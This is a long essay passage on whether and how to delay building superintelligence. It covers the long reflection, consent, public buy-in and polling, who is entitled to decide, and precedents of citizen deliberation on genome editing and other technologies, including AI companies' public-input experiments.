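The case for waiting so far has been that research might uncover facts, for example whether a model is dangerous. Some philosophers add that people may also be wrong about what is good. A superintelligence that safely did what its owners wanted could still make their moral mistakes permanent, so there would be reason to reflect before building it even if alignment were solved.

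### The long reflection

The best-known version of this idea is the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity works out what it values before making irreversible choices about its future. William MacAskill, a philosopher then at Oxford, described it in interviews in 2018. Hilary Greaves and colleagues included it in the research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and Toby Ord, also at Oxford, gave it a central place in his book *The Precipice* (2020). *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects many of the early passages.

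Ord's plan for humanity has three stages. People first reduce the risk of extinction, or of a collapse they could never recover from, to a very low level and keep it there. Then they reflect, and only afterwards make choices such as settling other star systems or redesigning human biology. Ord told Fitch in an interview for the Los Angeles Review of Books that the reflection would be a public conversation for anyone who wished to join, while others got on with their own projects.

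The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* entry lists estimates of how long the reflection should take: centuries or more (Ord), perhaps tens of thousands of years (Greaves and colleagues) and perhaps a million years (MacAskill).

MacAskill reasons from moral uncertainty, or doubt about which moral views are right. Aristotle thought about ethics as carefully as anyone and still defended slavery. People today are probably making errors just as bad, so they should look for those errors before spreading their values across the galaxy. MacAskill thinks little would be lost by waiting, compared with what follows. If humanity lasts another billion years, a 10,000-year wait would take up one part in 100,000 of that time, equivalent to about seven hours in an eighty-year life.

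Safety has to come first because the risk of catastrophe accumulates over a long reflection. Ord estimated on a Future of Life Institute podcast that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, a 1,000-year reflection would have an 84% chance of ending in disaster. Ord puts natural risks alone, mostly supervolcanoes, at about one in 10,000 a century. That adds up to only 1% over 10,000 years but 63% over a million, so MacAskill's longest version would need protection from natural risks as well as human-made ones.

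Because of this order, the long reflection is not an argument for halting AI for thousands of years, and neither MacAskill nor Ord proposes that. In MacAskill's 2018 version, advanced AI already runs the economy and helps with the philosophy. He considers it reckless to tell such systems to work out what is right and then do it. AI would supply arguments, and people would keep making the decisions or hand them over very gradually.

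### Could anyone hold the world still?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, objected in 2021 that a long reflection would need a world government able to suppress change. He argued that most irreversible change comes from many small choices that add up over a few decades until they are impractical to reverse. A government that wanted to prevent this for centuries would have to intrude much further into people's lives than one that only guarded against nuclear war or pandemics. People who grew up in such a world might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

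A review of MacAskill's later book, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), calls postponing irreversible change common sense but raises a similar problem. A self-replicating probe that left the solar system could start colonies beyond anyone's control, and nobody knows how small such a probe could be. Governments might therefore have to regulate anything that looked like space travel as strictly as the United States regulates nuclear power.

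Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, thinks reaching safety may decide the choices that people meant to leave open. They might need a global government, or a single power that held all the bombs, to end the risk of nuclear war, and they might first enhance their own brains to reason well enough about ethics. Stocker also expects somebody to break the reflection early because the first group to settle the galaxy would gain so much. The more people expect this, the less reason anyone has to hold back, and he concludes the chance of completing the reflection would be zero.

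That conclusion is too strong. People in a stag hunt can cooperate if each can see the others cooperating, though keeping that up for 10,000 years would be much harder. Stocker's point about the order of decisions is better, and it already applies to AI. A single world project to build AI safely, or the surveillance needed to enforce a long pause, might settle who rules before anyone had reflected on it.

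Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, worries that restricting physical progress during a long reflection would undermine the rationality that moral progress depends on. One reason, given by a commenter on *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent defence of the idea, is that people find mistakes in their arguments by trying things out. Even if each step is 99% reliable, an argument with 100 steps has only a 37% chance of being right throughout.

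Defenders of the long reflection have mostly responded by weakening the proposal. *For A Deep Reflection* points out that Ord never meant it as an exact proposal, and argues that AI could eventually help people make more progress in a few years than they could otherwise make in 1,000. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, quotes the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who suspects that reflection may continue alongside action instead of forming a separate phase. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim called "viatopia", a society on course for an excellent future without yet knowing what that future will be. He lists very low catastrophic risk, a wide range of open options, and debates in which better arguments win out over time among its likely features.

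The faster version has a problem when the irreversible step is building superintelligence, because people cannot ask a superintelligence whether to build the first one. They could consult existing models, but those come from companies with a stake in the answer.

### Would people agree in the end?

In 2018, MacAskill hoped that very well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one, but he has since become more doubtful. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that present agreement doesn't go very deep. Nearly everyone values health and wealth because they help with almost any goal. Once people have plenty of both, they must decide what to use them for, and someone who wants to maximize pleasure will want a very different future from someone who wants to satisfy people's preferences. Some agreement also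 comes from pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 because the US government insisted, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Even if moral truths exist, people might avoid learning them, or discover them and not care. If there are no such truths, people who start with different moral views have little reason to converge.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade. People with conventional values might keep the Milky Way, while those who want to create as many happy lives as possible take the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want. But trade requires that several groups still have something to offer, so it would not help much if one company or government already controlled everything.

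In a related doubt, Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, argues that careful and well-meaning people will avoid most terrible outcomes anyway if they control the future. The greater danger is that they never get control. Keeping options open is therefore worth much less if nobody can be sure who will choose among them.

### A shorter wait before a particular step

These objections are much weaker against a limited delay before one particular step. A government can postpone one step and leave the rest of society free to change, and Hanson himself allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. People also don't have to agree on the meaning of life to decide, for example, whether to let AI command weapons without human approval, or whether a company may create millions of AI systems that might be able to suffer.

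A delay for reflection makes sense only if more thought could change the decision and the people reflecting have the power to say no. It also needs an end date. A year or two would be enough for serious public debate on one question, and governments could probably enforce a delay that long.

But a couple of years would not correct errors like Aristotle's, since more than 2,000 years passed between his defence of slavery and its abolition in most of the world. Moral uncertainty is therefore a better reason to choose the more reversible version of a step than to delay it for any particular length of time. For example, a company that doesn't know whether its AI systems can suffer could create a few of them instead of a billion, and a government could let AI advise judges for a decade before letting it replace any.

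### Do people have to consent to the risk?

Including everyone affected needs its own justification, because reflection and inclusion can each happen without the other. A few philosophers could reflect for years in private, and a government could hold a referendum next month with no prior reflection. Since eight billion people cannot hold one conversation, inclusion has to mean that everyone has a fair chance to be heard or represented.

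One argument is based on consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission for a dangerous operation, even one that will probably help. If exposing people to a grave risk without their agreement wrongs them, and superintelligence would expose everyone to such a risk, then its developers need everyone's agreement. The Future of Life Institute uses this idea when it complains that companies are proceeding without "broad public consent".

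The weak point of the argument from consent is that consent belongs to individuals, so if everyone had to agree, one person could block anything. People also live with many risks that nobody asked them about, such as aircraft flying over their houses. Endangering people may be worse than failing to save them, but someone who dies because a cure came late didn't consent to the delay either.

A fair collective decision is a more realistic requirement than individual consent. It gives everyone at risk a say without letting any one person block the decision. Even this would go far beyond current practice. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, where most frontier developers are, and about 21% live in either the United States or China. An agreement between the two governments could cover 90% of the world's AI compute even though nearly four-fifths of the people at risk live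 in neither country.

Children and people not yet born have no vote anywhere. Ord suggested to Fitch that official representatives of future generations could have seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, though the commissioner has no vote in its parliament. Such officials have to guess what future people would want. Ord thinks this is fairly easy for climate change but admits that nobody can say exactly how future people would weigh faster technology against long-term survival.

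### Do more people judge better?

A large group can be right more often than any of its members. The Marquis de Condorcet proved a simple version of this in 1785. Suppose a question has a right answer, each person has a 55% chance of finding it, and people make their mistakes independently. A majority of 101 people will then be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 people more than 99.9% of the time. Diversity helps because people with different backgrounds are less likely to make the same mistake.

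But if each person has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority of 1,001 will be wrong more than 99.9% of the time. Most people might do that badly on a misleading technical question, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests is hiding its intentions. People may also not judge independently. If a thousand people repeat the same commentator, their majority is no more likely to be right than the commentator is.

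*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) proposes that the public should set values and priorities while experts work out how to implement them. This is sensible, but Condorcet's proof may not apply to the questions left to the public, since questions of value may have no right answer. A better reason to ask people about values is that they know things about their own lives that experts don't, such as what their job means to them or how much risk they would accept for a cure.

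### Will a fair decision last longer?

People may accept a decision they dislike if they think it was made fairly. In a study of Chicago residents, the psychologist Tom Tyler found that people obeyed the law more because they thought it was legitimate than because they feared punishment. Legitimacy would matter a lot for a slowdown, which might have to outlast several elections and a fall in the stock market.

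Rose offers Taiwan as evidence that public participation builds trust. Citizens' trust in the government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, according to Audrey Tang, who was digital minister for part of that time and introduced new ways of consulting the public. But trust may also have risen because voters replaced the ruling party in 2016, and because Taiwan contained Covid better than almost any other country in 2020. The consultations may have helped, but these figures cannot show how much.

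The argument also assumes that a slowdown depends on the public's compliance. Ordinary people cannot train a frontier model, so a slowdown fails only if a company or government with a lot of chips breaks it. Voters can punish a democratic government for doing so, but not an authoritarian one. A fair process could also approve a race, and that approval would make the race harder to stop.

### What would count as public buy-in?

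The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* proposes a prohibition on superintelligence that would be lifted only if most scientists agreed it was safe and there was also "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's release on 22 October 2025. The signatories included Prince Harry, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

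Since both conditions must hold, scientists and the public each have a veto. If scientists agreed that a superintelligence would be safe, the public could still refuse to live alongside one.

Dean Ball, who signed the AI employees' statement the following summer, called the October statement counterproductive and silly. Mowshowitz recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball thought enforcing it would take a dangerous degree of global control and did not see how research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had written that nobody should ever build it. Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a fair defence of the prohibition, but it works less well for the condition for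 lifting it, because somebody will eventually have to decide whether the public has agreed.

The signatories did not say how anyone would tell. There are several possible tests, and all of them can be gamed.

| Test | What would meet it | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion polls | A large majority in favour, over several years | Choose the wording or the moment |
| A vote in the legislature | A law that permits superintelligence | Lobby, or hide the permission in a larger bill |
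| A referendum | Voters approve a specific proposal | Outspend the other side, or use AI to persuade voters |
| A citizens' assembly | Members approve after hearing evidence | Pick the question and the witnesses |
| Use of AI products | Most people use them willingly | Count people whose employers make them use AI |

Developers have an obvious motive to sway public opinion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, remembers hearing there that the company had to sell the public on advanced AI or people would not let it build any. Opponents could cheat too, by demanding a bigger majority each time. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, would have met the two conditions.

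It also matters which public has to agree. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, but only 39% of Americans did. (Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country as a whole.) A worldwide vote might therefore approve something most Americans would reject.

### What polls say about slowing AI

American polls show broad support for caution, but how much depends on the question.

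- In April 2023, just after the first pause letter, Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked 2,444 US adults about a pause on some kinds of AI research. It found 51% in favour and 25% against. YouGov had just found 58% to 61% in favour, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities thought its own more neutral question might explain the difference.
- In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 US adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Keeping the rules won by 80% to 9%.
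- In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 US adults on superhuman AI. It reported that 64% wanted nobody to develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or ever, while 5% supported fast development without regulation.

The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and its 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want one until superhuman AI is safe. Gallup mentioned a drawback, slower development, and still found a very large majority. But nearly four in five people in the same survey said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many respondents must want both caution and a lead over other countries. The majority might well disappear if a pollster asked whether the United States should pause while China carried on.

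These three polls are also old by AI standards, since they predate the incidents of summer 2026. In June 2026, Rose reported that nearly eight in ten Americans considered government regulation of AI urgent, though people can consider regulation urgent without wanting a slowdown.

A poll records what people say after a few seconds' thought. In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of Cincinnati asked people about a fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third gave an opinion. Many people have real views about AI, but few have considered how a pause would work or what they would give up for it, and they can answer a poll without doing so. In deliberation, people hear evidence, question witnesses and have to answer those who disagree, so their final view may differ a lot from the one they started with.

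Polls are still useful for checking claims to speak for the public. In polls that offered the fastest possible AI development as an option, fewer than one in ten people chose it, so no company can honestly say that the American public has asked it to race.

### Who is entitled to decide?

For now, company leaders make most of the decisions. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that they should not set the pace. He directs his argument at Amodei, whom he considers more sincere than his rivals. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. He thinks all the proposals in Amodei's September essay would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise any that got in its way.

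Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them. An evaluator who sits among Anthropic employees and earns a fifth as much as they do will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before it collapsed in 2001.

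Amodei's November proposals would partly address this by making evaluators compulsory, but it would still matter who paid them. Karpf's main point stands even if Amodei is completely honest, because someone whose fortune depends on going faster is badly placed to judge when to stop. Company leaders need permission to impose a grave risk on everyone else, but not to slow down.

Markets don't give everyone affected a say either. What people pay for AI shows how much they want it, and no committee could collect that information. But the price of a subscription doesn't include the danger to people who never bought one, and people who want a world without superintelligence can't buy it. Those with more money also have more influence.

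Expert bodies know much more, and Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry. But while experts can estimate a risk, an AI researcher is no better qualified than a nurse to say how much risk other people should accept. In Jones's model of a single gamble on AI, the highest acceptable chance of extinction ranges from about 2% to 35%, depending on how quickly extra income loses its value to people. AI safety is also a small field, and many of its experts have worked for AI companies or may want to.

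Elected legislatures have the best claim to speak for the public on AI. Voters choose legislators and can remove them, and legislators have to weigh AI against everything else the public wants. Nobody elected the people who sign open letters or turn up at consultations. On this view, a special process for AI would only give people who lost an election another chance to get the policy they wanted.

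The objection is strong, but elections are a crude way to find out what people think about AI. A voter who wants slower AI and lower taxes may find no candidate who offers both. AI companies can spend far more on lobbying than people who worry about the technology. A legislature can also decide by doing nothing, and Congress has so far passed none of the bills that would slow the companies. These problems justify giving legislators better advice, but not taking the decision away from them. Experts could tell them how large a risk is, and ordinary people who had heard the evidence could tell them whether it was worth taking. Legislators could reject the advice, but they would have to explain why.

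A national legislature also represents only its own citizens. It can forbid a dangerous step within its borders without asking anybody else, but if it approves a step that endangers the whole world, people in other countries can fairly object that they were not asked.

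## What have public deliberations on technology achieved?

Governments have asked panels of ordinary people for advice on new technologies since the 1980s. They have sometimes followed the advice but often ignored it. The closest precedent for AI is human embryo editing, where scientists made public agreement a condition for going ahead ten years before the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence did the same for AI.

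### Genome editing and "broad societal consensus"

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell, and the resulting child can pass the change on to its own children. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which dates from 2012, made this much easier. In December 2015, science academies from the United States, Britain and China held a three-day summit on human gene editing in Washington. The organising committee's statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), called heritable editing in patients irresponsible until the safety problems were solved and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". One of the committee's concerns was irreversibility, since altered genes would be hard to remove from the population and would not stay in one country.

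The committee did not say whose agreement counted, how to measure it or who should determine whether it existed. It asked the academies to create a permanent international forum that would include patients, disabled people, faith leaders and members of the public. Ten of the committee's twelve members were scientists or doctors.

In November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited embryos to make them resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. A Chinese court later jailed him for three years. The organisers condemned the experiment, but their closing *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (National Academies, 2018) no longer mentioned societal consensus. They listed other criteria, such as independent oversight and a compelling medical need, and said it was time to define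 a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. They also asked for an international forum, as the first committee had in 2015.

The philosopher Françoise Baylis, who had served on the first committee, objected in Issues in Science and Technology's *Human Genome Editing*. David Baltimore, who chaired both committees, was among the critics accusing He of ignoring the condition that the second committee had left out. Other critics attacked the second committee's statement and called for an indefinite moratorium until society reached a consensus. Alta Charo, a law professor on that committee, replied that a global consensus was impossible, and asked whether a majority, a poll or a vote would establish it. Baylis says that consensus means neither unanimity nor majority rule, and that the process of seeking it may matter most.

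Charo was right about the condition as the first committee wrote it. Baylis's version doesn't fix it, because a regulator who must approve or refuse a treatment needs to know when the process has finished. But it was too early to call the task impossible, because nobody had seriously tried to find out what people around the world thought. Baylis suspects the real objection was to sharing the decision with people outside science.

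In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including some of CRISPR's inventors, asked governments to forbid clinical use of heritable genome editing for around five years (Reints, 2019, *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing*). They wanted the time for public deliberation, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later*. After the moratorium, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and found broad agreement among its own citizens. This made the consensus condition easier to meet, because a national parliament can declare a question settled. But governments never jointly adopted the moratorium.

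At the third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" and noted that societal debate had not concluded (Royal Society, *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit*, 2023). Their minimum conditions for clinical use were safety, legal approval and oversight, and again did not include consensus. The World Health Organization had published a governance framework in 2021 and planned to review progress after three years. It had published no review by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*.

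### The global assembly that did not meet

In *Science*, Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues (2020) proposed a global citizens' assembly that would hear experts and advocates for a week or more, talk in small groups and write recommendations. It might consider, for example, whether there should be global principles for regulating genome editing. According to CSPO's *Public Deliberations on Human Genome Editing*, the plan became one hundred people meeting for five days, after deliberations in individual countries.

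Two of the national events went ahead. In June 2021, about two dozen Australians met for five days in the old parliament building in Canberra and mostly identified questions that policymakers needed to address. The University of Canberra's *Ordinary Australians at centre of genome editing conversation* (2021) announced the global assembly for 2022. *Anticipation in the biosciences and the human right to science* still described it as "yet-to-be-implemented" in February 2024, and it apparently still has not met. The organisers planned it as a non-governmental body, so no government was expecting its conclusions.

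The British event, in September 2022, was a jury of 21 people with genetic conditions in their families. Curato, Parry and van Dijk (2023), in *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report*, report that the organisers chose 24 people from about 100 applicants, but three of the 24 could not attend because of their condition. After four days, all 21 jurors agreed that the government should consider debating a change in the law to allow embryo editing for serious conditions, which is still illegal in Britain. A minority thought the debate should not happen yet.

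A random sample of the public might have answered differently, but the organisers wanted to know whether the people most likely to be offered the treatment were pushing for it. Even in this small group, some jurors felt unheard. Jurors from ethnic minorities raised unequal access to health care, and Curato and colleagues observed that the point drew little response at the tables, although the jury later added it to all its recommendations. In *Toward a Global Deliberative System for Genome Editing*, Dryzek (2025) concludes from such events that random selection is not enough. He suggests also recruiting some people with a stake in the outcome and extra people with unusual views.

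### Where embryo editing stands now

In May 2025, a week after a fourth summit, three organisations that represent the gene and cell therapy field called for a ten-year moratorium (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). If governments had adopted the five-year moratorium in 2019, it would have expired in 2024, and much of the field would have wanted a further ten years.

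Companies have started to prepare anyway. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a June 2025 gathering in Berkeley of around 100 investors, entrepreneurs, scientists and interested parents, as many people as the global assembly would have had. A New York start-up, Origin Genomics, now tests gene editors on donated embryos. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, told NPR in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) that she hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift its ban on the Food and Drug Administration considering trials. The technique has also become more precise. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports two new studies in which scientists edited embryos by changing single letters of DNA instead of cutting through both strands.

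Researchers and investors are working to meet the 2015 summit's safety condition, but almost nobody is working to meet its consensus condition. Restraint has held well, since He Jiankui is the only person known to have produced gene-edited babies. But laws in about 70 countries and the threat of prison explain that better than the summit statement does. If safety improves and legislators change the law, the lack of consensus will not stop others from doing the same.

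Britain dealt differently with a related technique, mitochondrial donation, which replaces faulty DNA outside the cell's nucleus. Girls born this way can pass the change on to their own children. The government asked the fertility regulator to consult the public, and in 2012 the regulator held workshops and open meetings and commissioned a survey. The House of Commons approved the technique in 2015 by 382 votes to 128. Baylis complains that British scientists broke ranks with the rest of the world, and she has a point, because no other country had a say. But within Britain, the regulator was responsible for consulting the public and Parliament was responsible for the decision.

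In 2024, South Africa's health research ethics council issued guidelines that set out a route towards heritable human genome editing. It had consulted only research ethics committees, not the public. The guidelines drew heavy criticism and were gone within about a year. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* blames the lack of wider consultation. But critics also objected to the prospect of edited children, and they might have done so after any consultation.

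The "strong public buy-in" condition for superintelligence has the same defect as the 2015 condition. Unless a government assigns a body to decide when the public has agreed, the condition will probably work as a permanent ban for people who take it seriously, and others will drop it once the technology looks ready.

### National and global assemblies

Some other public deliberations had a clearer effect. The table shows how the main ones worked, with costs where they are known.

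| Process | Who took part | How organisers found them | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish consensus conferences, from 1987 | About 14 people each | Volunteers, picked for variety | Two weekends, then three or four days | Roughly $100,000 each |
| Texas electricity polls, 1996–98 | A few hundred customers of each of eight utilities | Random sample | A weekend each | – |
| "GM Nation?", Britain, 2003 | Thousands of people at some 675 meetings | Anyone could come | Six weeks | About £500,000 |
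| Irish Citizens' Assembly on abortion, 2016–17 | 99 people and a judge | A polling company matched them to the population | Five weekends | – |
| French climate convention, 2019–20 | 150 people | Random telephone numbers, then balancing | Seven weekends | Over €5 million |
| Global Assembly on climate, 2021 | 100 people | A lottery of places, then of people living there | 68 hours online | – |

Denmark's parliament created a Board of Technology in the 1980s to inform its own debates. After the board's first conference, on gene technology, parliament kept genetically modified animals out of a public research programme. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, it allowed irradiation only for dried spices. Members of parliament may already have favoured these restrictions. Bjørn Bedsted says in CRISPR Medicine News' *Genome editing must be democratised say leading scientists and practitioners*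 that the board's assemblies on genome editing have also shaped the Danish debate, though he works for the board. The government ended the board's public funding in 2011, and the board is now a private foundation.

In Texas, state regulators required electricity companies to consult their customers before planning new power plants. At eight weekend events of briefings and discussion, the average share of customers willing to pay a little more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The companies began buying wind power, and in 1999 the state passed a law requiring more of it. Texas now produces more wind power than any other state. Strong winds and federal tax credits explain much of that growth, but the consultations influenced the first investments.

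"GM Nation?" was a public debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops. More than half of the people who returned its 37,000 questionnaires said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain. But people who volunteer to discuss GM crops tend to have strong opinions already, and a separate survey of a representative sample found many more people who were undecided. In March 2004, the government rejected GM beet and oilseed rape, mainly because field trials had shown that the way farmers sprayed them harmed wildlife. It approved one type of GM maize with conditions, but its maker, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks because the conditions made it uneconomic.

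British farmers have still not grown genetically modified crops commercially, as opponents wanted. Supermarkets had already taken modified food off their shelves in 1999 after customers objected, so the debate was probably not the main reason.

Ireland's assembly had the clearest result, although it concerned law and ethics more than technology. The constitution banned nearly all abortions, and only a referendum could change it. In April 2017, 87% of the members voted against keeping the ban as it stood, and 64% wanted abortion to be allowed for any reason. A parliamentary committee then proposed somewhat narrower changes than the assembly had recommended. In May 2018, 66% of voters supported repeal, and a new law took effect in January 2019. Polls had favoured some liberalisation before the assembly met, but party leaders had avoided the subject for years. The assembly gave them a reason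 to act.

France's convention had to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Emmanuel Macron promised that its proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulation. The members made 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, and his government and parliament weakened many others. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. The members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had followed their proposals. That grade was fair given Macron's promise, though harsh compared with what most assemblies achieve, since parts of a major law came from 150 people chosen by lot.

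The Global Assembly had one member for every 80 million people in the world. Its members wrote a declaration and presented it at the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021. The assembly had no formal role there, and nothing in the final agreement clearly came from it. It did show that people from dozens of countries can deliberate together for weeks, even when many need interpreters and some cannot read. The organisers of the genome assembly had never held such a deliberation.

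### What AI companies did with the public's advice

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each through its "Democratic inputs to AI" programme to try out ways of letting the public influence how AI behaves. Nearly 1,000 teams had applied. The projects produced methods and software, but no rule that OpenAI had to follow. The company then set up a small team to continue the work. In August 2025, it published a comparison between the views of about 1,000 people from various countries and its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The views mostly matched the document, and OpenAI changed some parts where they didn't. The participants answered a survey and did not deliberate with each other.

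Anthropic went further with an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. In 2023, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. Researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles used in training. About half of it overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written. The researchers trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social characteristics tested, such as age and disability.

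Anthropic did not release that model, but in 2024 it added one principle drawn from the exercise to Claude 3's constitution, which contained dozens. Under this principle, the model should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. This is probably the clearest case of public input changing a model that millions of people used.

Meta's community forums, run with Stanford University, were closer to real deliberation. In 2022, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries met in small groups by video to discuss bullying in virtual reality. A year later, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Meta said it would take the results into account, but it is hard to identify a decision the company reversed because of them.

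Since 2024, the Collective Intelligence Project has also regularly run Global Dialogues, in which about 1,000 people around the world give their views on AI and rate each other's answers. The dialogues are a good source of opinions from countries that most polls leave out, but no law or company policy can yet be confidently traced to them.

None of the companies asked participants in their exercises whether to build more capable models, or how fast. Participants could influence how a chatbot behaved, but not the more commercially important decision to train its successor.

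Governments have begun to include AI in their own panels. About 150 randomly selected Europeans completed a three-month panel on democracy that included AI among its subjects, and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, the Commission said the proposals would inform its work, which is a weak commitment. In Britain, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare used deliberative research alongside polls and a call for evidence. It is too early to know whether either effort has changed anything.

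### Does deliberation change people's minds?

The best-known experiment is America in One Room. In September 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues at Stanford brought more than 500 registered voters from across the United States to Texas for a long weekend. The voters read balanced briefings, talked in mixed groups with moderators and questioned experts. A comparison group answered the same questions at home. On most of 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together. Each side's feelings towards the other warmed by roughly 13 points on a 100-point scale, while the comparison group changed little. A year later, the participants were still more politically engaged than the comparison group.

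Discussion alone does not have this effect. In 2005, Cass Sunstein and colleagues put about 60 people into small groups, some made up of liberals from Boulder, Colorado, and others of conservatives from Colorado Springs. After talking about climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions, most of the groups became more extreme, and their members disagreed less with each other. An assembly on AI made up only of worried people, or only of enthusiasts, would probably become more extreme too.

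People can also learn enough to question experts. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* describes juries on the use of health data whose members sought out missing information and often changed their opinions. The study compared questionnaires from before and after, with no control group. It also cites a 2004 American manual for such juries, which estimated that finding one juror by calling random numbers takes 180 calls, or 4,320 for a jury of 24. The few people who agree may be unusually patient or interested in politics.

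AI could make deliberation cheaper. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study in *Science* of an AI mediator they call the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher of public debate. It works in five steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
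3. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
4. The members criticise the winning statement in writing.
5. The system drafts new statements that respond to the criticism, and the members vote.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, roughly as if four people in 100 had changed sides on an evenly split question. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who mirrored the British population.

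These effects are real but modest. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the study doesn't show that AI mediates better than a professional. The group members also never spoke to each other. A statement that everyone can accept may be vague, and the procedure doesn't check whether it is true. If the subject were AI, the AI mediator's developer would have a stake in the outcome.

Researchers have since used similar methods outside the laboratory. Between April and July 2024, Andrew Konya and colleagues used language models and repeated voting with about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peace campaigners. The process produced joint statements that at least 84% of participants on each side supported. That is impressive during a war, but peace campaigners are much more willing to agree than other Israelis and Palestinians, and the study had no control group.

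In Britain, the think tank Demos is running a €1 million trial with two local councils. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that more than 1,200 residents of Camden, in London, answered a question about social care online. Of these, 41 were chosen at random to reflect the population and then discussed the question over three sessions. Several disliked the audio-only parts and wanted to see each other, so people may listen less in cheaper formats.

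### Why some assemblies changed decisions and others didn't

In Denmark, Texas and Ireland, the organisation that asked for advice needed it for a decision it had the power to make. No authority had asked the genome juries or the Global Assembly for advice, and they had little effect. Organisers and evaluators reported that the discussions mostly went well. Who asks the question therefore matters more than how well the discussion goes.

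Official backing isn't enough, since Britain's government paid for "GM Nation?" and France's president launched the climate convention. A narrow question helps. The Irish members voted on one article of the constitution, whereas the French members produced 149 proposals, which let ministers pick among them and gave every affected industry something to lobby against. The Irish referendum also mattered, because voters who distrusted an assembly of 99 strangers could reject its advice.

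A larger sample looks more encouraging. In 2020, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collected 289 deliberative processes used by public authorities. Only 55 had data on the outcome, and in 76% of those, the authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations. But officials are more likely to keep records of successes, and many of the cases concerned local matters such as town planning.

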